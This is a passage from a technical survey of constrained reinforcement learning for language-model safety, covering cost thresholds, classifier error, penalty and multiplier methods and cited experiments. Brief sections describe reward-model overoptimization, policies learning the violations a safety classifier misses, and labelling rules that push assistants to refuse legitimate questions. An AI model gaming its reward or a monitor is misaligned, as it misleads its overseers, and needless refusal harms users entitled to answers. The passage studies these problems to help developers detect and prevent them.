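By this count the older model classifies only 58% of answers correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues measured. Ji, Hong and colleagues also found that the zero of their cost model matched the line human raters drew between safe and unsafe answers. A model that flags almost every answer, including all the unsafe ones, may have its zero in the wrong place. A developer can check this by scoring a few hundred answers that people have already labelled.

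The two teams also got conflicting results on whether a plain classifier makes a good training signal. When Dai and colleagues trained an assistant on a classifier's scores, its harmlessness improved much less than with their cost model. But when Pandit and colleagues used their classifier in the older training method, without the fixed penalty they also propose, the share of responses that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. Each team used its own prompts, so the question is still open.

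### Ignoring the user's intent

Pandit and colleagues label any response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated or presumed intent. Annotators therefore don't have to guess why someone is asking, and a user can't get a harmful answer labelled safe by lying about the reason.

It also means that some people cannot get a useful answer. The reply about the lock counted as safe because it didn't explain how to pick one. A reply that gave the novelist a realistic description would probably have counted as unsafe, since a burglar could use it too. The same problem affects a nurse asking about lethal doses or a student of computer security. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that systems often block educational questions about hacking or poison, and they leave modelling intent to future work. Their annotation guide does allow educational content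 that is "benign in intent", so annotators still have to judge intent in some cases.

The labelling rule is part of the standard. A limit of "at most 1% unsafe responses" is much stricter if "unsafe" includes anything a criminal might find useful, and an assistant trained to meet that version of the limit will refuse more often.

### Where thresholds come from

Some thresholds, including Roy and colleagues' 90% and 99%, come from outside the training process, for example from a law, a contract or a designer's decision. These requirements may first need converting, such as from a daily count to a rate. If a company accepts ten harmful responses a day and its assistant writes a million, the threshold is 0.001%, which is too low to confirm with a test on a thousand prompts.

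A developer can also measure the reference policy and require the new policy to do at least as well. This works for a behaviour that is already good enough but might get worse during training. If the reference policy makes false claims in 2% of responses, a 2% limit stops training from raising that rate to make the policy more helpful. This is a poor choice for a behaviour that needs to improve, because it requires no improvement over the reference policy. For example, the model that Dai and colleagues started from gave harmful responses to 53% of their evaluation prompts, and the rate fell to 2.45% after three rounds of training.

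### When a higher score stops meaning better behaviour

A policy can also keep raising its learned score without getting any better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised a policy against the second model. Past a certain point, raising the second model's score can lower the gold score. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still treats this as a central concern and advises checking the final system against fresh human judgements.

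In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of text quality. They set a threshold for each model at its "proxy point", the score beyond which it no longer tracks real quality, and used constraints to keep the policy from exceeding it. This reverses the usual use of a threshold, because it limits something desirable. They also found that the proxy points depend on how strongly the reward models correlate, so a developer can't reliably locate each one in isolation. They proposed a method that searches for the points during a single training run.

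A later test was less favourable to the constrained method. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of three sizes on labels from a gold model and compared their own method with several others, including the constrained one. The constraint held the learned score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing, so the same learned score corresponded to different levels of quality at different times.

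Their measurements suggest why. On responses similar to its training data, the reward model agreed with the gold model on which of two responses was better 75.9% of the time. On responses containing words its training data didn't support in that context, agreement fell to 58.1%, when guessing would give 50%. The share of such responses grew during training. A proxy point found early in training can therefore be out of date by the end, so it is safer to use it as a signal to check with human judges than as a guarantee of quality.

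### Is there room under every threshold?

Before training, the developer should find out whether any policy can meet all the thresholds with something to spare. In symbols, there should be a policy π̄ with

J_Ck(π̄) < d_k for every k.

A policy is strictly feasible if it meets every threshold with room to spare, and Slater's condition holds if such a policy exists. A policy that meets every threshold but sits exactly on one of them is feasible but not strictly feasible. The reference policy has no room to spare on any threshold set at its own level, so it is not strictly feasible when such thresholds are used.

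The room under the thresholds limits how large the Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the constraints, need to be. Suppose π̄ beats every threshold by at least ξ, and π* is the best feasible policy. If the developer allows policies that randomise, there are multipliers λ_k for which no policy gets a higher total than J_R(π*) when the total is its reward plus λ_k times its room under each threshold. Applying this to π̄ gives

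J_R(π̄) + ξ·Σλ_k ≤ J_R(π*), and so Σλ_k ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄))/ξ.

Suppose the only limit is 5 harmful responses per thousand. The best assistant that meets it averages 7.5 for helpfulness, and a more cautious one averages 6.0 with 1 harmful response per thousand. The cautious assistant is 4 per thousand below the limit, so the multiplier is at most (7.5 − 6.0)/4, or about 0.38 points of helpfulness for each harmful response per thousand. If the cautious assistant were only 0.1 per thousand below the limit, the bound would be 15, and with no room below the limit there would be no bound.

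A developer can test the condition by ignoring the reward and training a policy to minimize its largest excess over any threshold. If that excess becomes clearly negative, a strictly feasible policy exists. If it doesn't, the thresholds may be incompatible or the training may have failed. An assistant that refuses everything will often meet limits on harm, but it will fail a minimum for answering questions.

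Indicator costs with a threshold of zero can never satisfy Slater's condition, which requires a policy strictly below the threshold, because a frequency can't be negative. A developer who wants a behaviour never to occur therefore loses the bound on the multiplier. Setting the threshold slightly above zero restores the bound if some policy keeps the frequency below the new threshold, but the standard then allows the behaviour to occur occasionally.

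Roy and colleagues showed how an unreachable threshold can disrupt training. For 7.5 million steps, they required a game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and then switched to a limit it could meet. While the impossible limit was in force, its multiplier kept growing, the agent's estimates of future returns became very inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed. Bounding the relative size of the multipliers prevented the collapse.

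If a cost stays above its threshold while the multiplier keeps climbing, the constraints may be infeasible. Slow learning can look the same at first, so it helps to look for a strictly feasible policy before the main training run.

### Errors in the measurement

All of this assumes that the measured rate is the true rate. Suppose a classifier misses a fifth of violations and never flags a harmless response. If training brings the measured rate down to 1%, the true rate is 1%/0.8 = 1.25%. To hold the true rate at 1%, the developer has to set the threshold for the measured rate at 0.8%.

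Real classifiers also raise false alarms. If p is the true rate of violations, r the share of violations that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless responses that it flags, the measured rate is

m = r·p + f·(1 − p).

When violations are rare, the second term dominates. Ji, Hong and colleagues tested five safety classifiers available in 2024. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

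| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Measured rate when 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 59% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 87% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 11% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Ji, Hong and colleagues' own | 94% | 7.7% | 8.5% |

With the last of these, an assistant that never wrote anything unsafe would still have a measured rate of 7.7%. It could meet a measured limit of 1% only by also giving up many harmless answers that the classifier flags. OpenAI's classifier, by contrast, misses so much unsafe text that an assistant with a true rate of almost 17% could meet the same limit.

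About half the answers in this test were unsafe, and most of the prompts asked about harmful subjects. False alarms are probably rarer on everyday questions, so a developer can't copy the false-alarm rate f from a published table. Solving the formula for the true rate gives p = (m − f)/(r − f). With the last classifier, an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate of p by about 1.2 points, more than the whole allowance. The developer needs human labels for a random sample of responses to the prompts the assistant will receive, including responses the classifier didn't flag.

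If 1% of responses are violations, more than half of all batches of 64 contain none, so a single batch this small is weak evidence of whether the policy meets the limit. Dai and colleagues instead used a moving average of the cost over recent batches.

The error rates can also change during training, as the drop from 75.9% to 58.1% shows for reward models, and a policy may learn to commit the violations its classifier misses. If the share of violations caught falls from 80% to 50%, a measured rate of 0.8% means a true rate of 1.6% instead of 1%. The developer therefore has to repeat the human labelling on new responses as the policy changes, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

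## Choosing between a fixed penalty and a constraint

Once a developer has defined a cost function and a threshold for an unwanted behaviour, they must choose between training with a fixed penalty and training with a constraint. The two methods can produce very different results, even in a problem with only two actions.

### Two actions and a limit of 30%

Suppose an agent can take a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0. Its average cost must not exceed 0.3. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost both equal p, so the best policy within the limit takes the risky action 30% of the time.

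With a fixed penalty of weight λ, the agent instead maximises

p − λ·p = (1 − λ)·p.

This is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. The agent always takes the risk if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all policies score 0, so the score doesn't steer training towards 30%.

The KL penalty that developers use with language models changes the result. Suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.5. The agent then maximises

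(1 − λ)·p − 0.5·[p·ln(2p) + (1 − p)·ln(2(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2(1 − λ). For p = 0.3 the left side is −0.847, so λ ≈ 1.42. A fixed penalty with that weight produces the policy that the constraint requires.

When training includes a KL penalty, a suitable weight may well exist, but the developer still has to find it. With a KL strength of 0.05, the right weight would be about 1.04. A weight 0.05 too low would raise the risk from 30% to 54%, and one 0.05 too high would lower it to 14%. With a strength of 0.5, the right weight would be about 1.42, and the same errors would give 32% and 28%. The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If a retrained reward model gave the risky action 2 points instead of 1, keeping the weight at 1.42 would lead to a risk of 76%, while a constraint limiting the risk to 30% would not need to change.

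### What a zero duality gap means

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint in one formula. For the two-action problem without the KL penalty, it is

L(p, λ) = p − λ·(p − 0.3).

The highest Lagrangian value that any policy reaches is 1 for λ = 0, 0.65 for λ = 0.5, 0.3 for λ = 1 and 0.6 for λ = 2. None of these is below 0.3, the best reward within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit always has a Lagrangian value at least as high as its reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these values and the best reward within the limit. Here both are 0.3, so the gap is zero.

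Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds for any constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy. Their proof is based on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Any two policies' frequencies can be mixed in any proportion, and some third policy will have the resulting frequencies. Its reward and costs are mixtures of theirs in the same proportion. The curve of best reward against cost limit therefore has none of the dents that would create a gap. In the same way, a random choice between assistants A and B beat assistant D on every behaviour.

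A zero gap gives the developer the value of the best policy but may not identify the policy itself. At λ = 1 in the two-action problem, always taking the risk scores as well as taking it 30% of the time. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but has to leave the base after each visit. Tossing a coin between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. No weights single out that policy:

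- If both regions have weights below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time.
- If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that region for good.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

This difficulty is common because constrained decision processes often require a policy that randomises, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't. In a two-state problem from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the only optimal policy is random for almost every distribution of starting states.

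Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent the current multipliers as an extra input and continuing to update them after training. The multiplier for a neglected region rises until the robot goes there. In a simulation with four regions, the robot met all its time requirements in each of 100 runs by switching between policies that would each fail alone. Such switching suits a patrol schedule but would be odd in a chat assistant, where a long run of harmless answers would make a harmful one more likely.

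### How far the result covers neural networks

The proof of a zero gap covers all possible policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let ε be the largest total difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of a policy and those of the network's closest imitation. The error is then at most

(B₀ + B·Σλ_k)·ε/(1 − γ),

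where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and the λ_k are the multipliers for slightly tighter limits. If both are 1, the only multiplier is 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the error is at most 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

Paternain and colleagues warn that most networks in use at the time did not satisfy their assumption. A robot's network typically outputs the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so it can't choose at random between swerving left and swerving right. This objection is weaker for language models, which give every possible next token its own probability. But the theory also assumes that, for any set of penalty weights, training gets within a fixed distance of the best policy, which is hard to verify for a large network.

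In a test of the theory, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when the best route was computed exactly for each multiplier, and it shrank more slowly with single gradient steps. When squares were grouped so that the policy had to treat them alike, coarser groups produced a larger gap, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

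### The case for constraints

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025; revised 2026) argues that developers should start from a constraint whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. The paper is about deep learning in general, and its experiments use small classifiers.

Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. A fixed penalty instead minimises cos x + c·sin x, where c is a fixed weight. That curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end and no value of c gives π/6. With c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With c above 1, it is at x = 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. Adapting the weight does not automatically fix this, because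 the simplest updates either oscillated or got stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, but they had to damp the updates.

The example is a weaker objection to fixed penalties in reinforcement learning, because policies can randomise. An agent that chose 0 and π/2 half the time each would average 0.5 on both sin x and cos x, which meets the limit on average and beats 0.87. The objection is stronger when the limit applies to every action, because then the agent can't use π/2 at all.

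The second argument is about tuning. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes, which control how quickly the multiplier changes.

| | Fixed penalty | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that ended within one point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
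| Other settings | 14 ended at 54% or less, 6 at 75% or more | 5 were too small to reach the target in time |
| Accuracy | 74% at the closest weight | 84% at the target |

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search could well find a penalty weight between 1 and 2.15 that hits the target. Their grid had no weights in that range, and the multiplier settled at 1.83. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a developer can choose a step size carelessly and still meet the threshold, while a penalty weight has to be nearly right.

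Searching for the right weight means training repeatedly. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a network that used at most 50% of its connections. They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then narrowed the interval five times, for seven training runs in all. The sixth run met the limit, at 46.9%, but they wanted a result within one percentage point of it. Removing more connections barely hurt performance in this experiment, although they say that removing too many does. Training accuracy was 99.97% with a quarter of the connections and 99.99% with half. A stronger reason to avoid the search is that the number of runs grows quickly with the number of requirements. With three penalties and seven candidate weights for each, trying every combination takes 343 runs.

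The adaptive multiplier added 5.2% to the training time of the linear classifier and 1.6% to that of the network. It needs only a few extra arithmetic operations per update, since both methods have to compute the cost anyway. The percentage should be even smaller for a language model, whose forward passes take far more computation.

The third argument for a constraint is accountability. A constraint sets the level the model has to meet, so anyone can check whether the model meets it, and a developer who relaxes the requirement has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that should treat two groups equally. Its developers accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

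This is a good argument for publishing thresholds, but a weaker one for using a particular training method. A developer who trains with a fixed penalty can still announce a limit of 5 harmful responses per thousand and test the finished assistant against it. Outsiders may learn very little from a constraint on a learned cost. For example, few people could say whether the average cost of −3 that Dai and colleagues used as a threshold is strict or lenient.

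### Objections and replies

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to their position.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| A penalty suits preferences and rough measures with no clear threshold. | They agree. A constraint would draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. |
| A fixed penalty fits standard training code. | Multiplier methods can use much of the same code while aiming at the stated level. |
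| Moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. | An acceptable compromise may still miss a non-negotiable requirement. |
| Constrained problems are hard to solve, because cost estimates are noisy and training may oscillate. | The penalised problem is just as noisy, and the developer also has to choose the weight. |
| A model may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. | Penalties have the same problem. |

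The concession about rough measures applies to much of language-model training, where the cost is often the output of a network with an uncertain zero point. The reply about noise is the least convincing. A fixed weight stays at the value the developer set, but a multiplier changes in response to every error in the cost estimate. Ramirez and colleagues themselves list fluctuating multipliers among the unsolved problems that keep constrained training from becoming routine.

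Older evidence also favours penalties. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) review experiments in which simple penalties beat Lagrangian methods at outlining regions in images and estimating body poses. They call this surprising because Lagrangian methods should do better in theory, and they attribute the result to unstable interaction between noisy network updates and multiplier updates.

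However, the penalties in those experiments were quadratic, and any penalty for a limit applied only when the limit was exceeded. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism. The results therefore provide little evidence about a fixed weight on the whole cost, and better evidence for a penalty that starts at the threshold.

### Charging only for the excess

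A rectified penalty is zero while the policy meets the limit and rises in proportion to any excess:

J_R(π) − λ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

In the two-action problem without the KL penalty, the agent now maximises p − λ·max(0, p − 0.3). Up to 30%, more risk increases the reward without any penalty. Above 30%, each additional unit of risk adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty. Any weight above 1 therefore gives exactly 30%, whereas the ordinary penalty gave 0% or 100%. The developer has to choose a large enough weight, which is much easier than finding one precise value.

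The same is true of CMDPs in general. Let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* the multiplier at the solution. Because the duality gap is zero, every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) − λ*·(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*).

A policy that exceeds the limit by v can therefore earn at most λ*·v more than π*. If the penalty weight is greater than λ*, the penalty for the violation is always larger than the gain. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. A strictly feasible policy gives an upper bound on λ*, and any weight above that bound is certain to be large enough. In the earlier example with a limit of 5 harmful responses per thousand, any weight above 0.38 points of helpfulness per extra harmful response per thousand would work.

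*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that a penalty on each episode whose cost exceeds the limit, if weighted heavily enough, makes every optimal policy meet the limit on average cost. The required weight grows with the reward the agent would lose by staying within the limit in every episode.

### Checking the bound in Certifiable Safe RLHF

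Pandit and colleagues use a rectified penalty to train language models, and they state a guarantee that doesn't require knowing λ*. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the rectified objective, and let v be the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Since π* pays no penalty and π̂ scores at least as well,

J_R(π̂) − λ·v ≥ J_R(π*), and so v ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*))/λ.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the difference in the numerator is at most R_max, so a weight of R_max/ε keeps the violation to at most ε. Pandit and colleagues give this constant, but their theorem allows rewards between −R_max and R_max. The difference can then be as large as 2R_max, so the weight has to be 2R_max/ε. Their proof misses the factor of 2 because it tacitly assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative average reward.

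A small example shows that the factor matters. Let the risky action have reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action reward −1 and cost 0, with a limit of 0 on average cost. R_max is then 1, so to keep the violation to at most 0.8, the published formula gives a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The risky action earns 2 more points of reward than the safe one and incurs a penalty of only 1.25, so the agent always takes it, and the violation is 1. With the corrected weight of 2.5, the agent never takes it.

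With realistic settings, neither version guarantees much. Pandit and colleagues used a weight of 20 and capped reward scores at 50, so even the smaller constant allows a violation of 50/20 = 2.5 on a cost scale that runs from 0 to 1. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty they used in training. They say they chose a moderate weight by experiment and that their algorithm does not use R_max.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and training method, then had people judge one response to each prompt. The team used its own prompts and 200 from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of how well language models resist attempts to get unsafe answers.

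| Cost model | Training method | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Older | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 to 11 percentage points with the older cost model and by 18 to 21 points with the new one. An independent safety classifier ranked the four combinations in the same order on JailbreakBench.

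It is less clear that the shape of the penalty caused the improvement. In a separate test, Pandit and colleagues compared a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. Many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe with the multiplier, while the fixed weight made all of them safe. They attribute the difference to the multiplier being unstable, but the fixed weight was also at least three times as large. A fair comparison would set the fixed weight within the multiplier's range or let the multiplier rise further.

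They list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, although their cost can't fall below 0. Taken literally, these thresholds would keep the penalty on permanently, making it an ordinary fixed penalty. Their plots show the limit at 0.5, so the minus sign is probably just notation.

The weight of 30 also made many answers much less helpful. In theory, a larger weight should do no harm once it exceeds λ*, but the algorithm averages the cost over a small batch of responses and applies the penalty whenever that average is above the threshold. If the two-action agent took the risk exactly 30% of the time, 35% of batches of four actions would exceed the limit by chance. The algorithm would then penalize the agent even though its policy was feasible, and a larger weight would push it further below the limit. So the rectified penalty still needs some tuning, although the range of good weights is probably wider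 than for an ordinary penalty.

Having several limits causes a further problem, which Kervadec and colleagues describe. Once a policy meets one limit, the penalty for that limit has no effect on the next update. An update made to meet a second limit can then violate the first again, and training may alternate between the two. They propose a modified logarithmic barrier. A standard barrier adds a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches a limit, which discourages violations before they occur, but training has to start from a policy that already meets every limit. With the modified version, training can start from any policy. In their image-segmentation experiments, it gave better accuracy and more stable training than earlier constrained methods, especially with many constraints.

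### Gates

A gate makes the reward for a response depend on whether the response passes a test. Meta used one in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the response had a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On an ordinary prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.16 was therefore rewarded only for helpfulness, and making it safer did not increase the reward.

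*HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training medical agents, has a stricter gate. Each task has a list of criteria, some of them safety-critical. If the agent misses any safety-critical criterion, its reward is 0. Otherwise, its reward is the share of all criteria it met. Agents in the tests often met 10 of 11 criteria but scored 0 because the one they missed was safety-critical. Many of the safety-critical criteria depend on whether the agent placed a particular order, which a program can check in the log.

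Such a gate applies to the reward for each attempt and does not limit how often the agent fails, so it is not a hard constraint. Suppose a cautious plan always passes the gate and meets 60% of the criteria, for an average reward of 0.60. A bolder plan misses a critical criterion and scores zero in one case out of five, but meets 90% of the criteria in the others. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours the bolder plan even though it endangers one patient in five. A developer who wants to rule out that plan has to add a limit on the failure rate.

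Several research teams published gated rewards for language models in 2026. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the model writes a plan for handling the request before it answers. The method has no separate safety constraint or multiplier. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

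In the row for incorrect plans, an unsafe answer receives a higher reward than a safe one. If the plan has probability q of being correct, the average reward is 2q − 0.5(1 − q) for a safe answer and −2q for an unsafe one, so the unsafe answer does better only when q is below 1/9, meaning the plan is very likely wrong. The full reward has other terms, including one for safety, that may remove this incentive.

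Gates can also guard against faults other than harm. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to look up safety rules when it needs them. The reward has separate points for safety and for not refusing sensitive but acceptable requests, but the whole reward is 0 if the model makes up a rule and presents it as one it looked up. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a judge's score for safety and helpfulness by a format score, which is 1 for a coherent, correctly structured response and 0 for any other. The format score acts as a gate, but it works as intended only if the judge's score is never negative. Otherwise, a harmful response could get a higher reward by being garbled, because its negative score would become 0.

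### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI published a multiplied reward in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that the company used for GPT-5. The older method taught a model either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new one grades the answer itself. For a prompt that raises safety questions, the reward is

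r = h·s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline cases fall in between. The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

Some invented scores show how this differs from a weighted sum.

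| Response | h | s | Product | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Useful answer with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| General advice, fully compliant | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Averaging the safety and usefulness scores rates dangerous instructions almost as highly as a bare refusal. Multiplying the scores instead gives dangerous instructions zero, however useful they are. It also encourages the model to do better than a bare refusal, because a safe but useless answer scores close to zero.

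Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the formula contains no threshold. As long as safety (s) is above 0, a model can make up for halving it by doubling helpfulness (h). In the table, the borderline answer scores higher than the fully compliant one. The formula also doesn't limit the share of responses that violate the policy.

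Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method. They compared the two on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety was similar on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

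Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test models: new method vs refusal training | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
| Released models: GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the comparison between the two test models is better evidence for the method.

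Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the new method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning. And since the alternative was refusal training, we can't tell from the experiment whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them or setting a constraint.

Reviewers still judged about one answer in ten unsafe, and a developer with a minimum standard would have to decide separately whether that rate was acceptable. If it wasn't, the formula has no threshold to tighten. The developer could replace s with s², which would lower the borderline answer in the earlier table from 0.54 to 0.32 and leave the fully compliant one at 0.50, but would then have to tune the exponent by trial and error, much like a penalty weight.

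## Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed penalty works only if the developer finds a suitable weight before training starts. Primal-dual training adjusts the weight while the policy learns, raising it when the policy exceeds a limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit.

### One round of training

For K limits, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k·(J_Ck(π) − d_k), with every λ_k ≥ 0.

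Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multipliers that make it as small as possible. The policy is the "primal" part and the multipliers are the "dual" part. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the policy to increase its reward minus λ_k times each cost.
2. Measure each cost on responses from the new policy, and subtract the limit to get the excess.
3. Add the excess, times a step size η, to the corresponding multiplier.
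4. Set any negative multiplier to zero.

The last three steps amount to the update λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η·(J_Ck(π) − d_k)). Without clipping at zero, a long run of harmless answers could make a multiplier negative, and the policy would then earn reward for harmful answers.

Suppose at most 5% of responses may be harmful, η is 10 and the multiplier starts at 0.

| Round | Measured rate | Excess | Change in λ | New λ |
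|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.07 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.04 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.01 | +0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4% | −0.01 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

In the fifth round, each harmful response costs the policy 1.1 points of reward.

A sensible step size depends on the units of the excess. If the developer recorded the excess in percentage points, a step size of 0.1 would give the same multipliers as 10 does here. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library for safe reinforcement learning, gives example code with a limit of 25 on the cost of an episode, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035.

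### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier was 1.1 after round 2, when 9% of responses were harmful, and 1.1 again after round 4, when only 4% were. It depends on the sum of past excesses over the limit, so it stays high after the policy has improved. The harm rate therefore tends to keep falling below the limit, making the policy somewhat less helpful, until the multiplier comes down. By the time the rate rises back to 5%, the multiplier is too low, and the rate goes above the limit.

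Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, a correction based on accumulated error. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot, its cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

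The earlier two-action problem, with its 30% limit on risk and no KL penalty, shows the mechanism exactly. The solution is a risk of p = 0.3 and a multiplier of λ = 1. If x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 1 are the distances from these values, the Lagrangian becomes 0.3 − x·y. This is a bilinear game, meaning that the score is linear in each player's choice. If both sides move at once with step size α, the updates are

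x ← x − α·y and y ← y + α·x.

The squares of the two new values sum to (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so every step increases the distance from the solution. The table uses α = 0.5 and starts with the right multiplier and a risk of 50%.

| Step | Risk | Multiplier | Distance from solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.28 | 0.28 |
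| 4 | 21% | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.26 | 0.35 |

Li and colleagues derive the same outward rotation for bilinear games with any number of variables. Smaller steps slow it down but don't reverse it. With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution still grows by 64% over 100 steps. Updating the policy first and then measuring the new policy to update the multiplier, as in the four steps above, stops the growth in this game, but the policy and multiplier then circle the solution indefinitely.

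### Why a good average is not enough

Over a full circle, the average risk is close to 30% and the average multiplier is close to 1. Much of the theory guarantees only average results like these. According to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), most guarantees for primal-dual methods cover averages or mixtures of policies, not the final policy.

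To benefit from such a guarantee, a developer would have to save many versions of the model and choose one at random for each user. Suppose half the versions take the risk 55% of the time and half take it 5% of the time. The mixture meets the 30% limit, but half the versions exceed it and the other half are more cautious than it requires. Averaging the networks' parameters would not reproduce the mixture's behaviour, because a network's behaviour is not proportional to its parameters. Developers usually release one version, so they need last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policy itself approaches the solution as training goes on.

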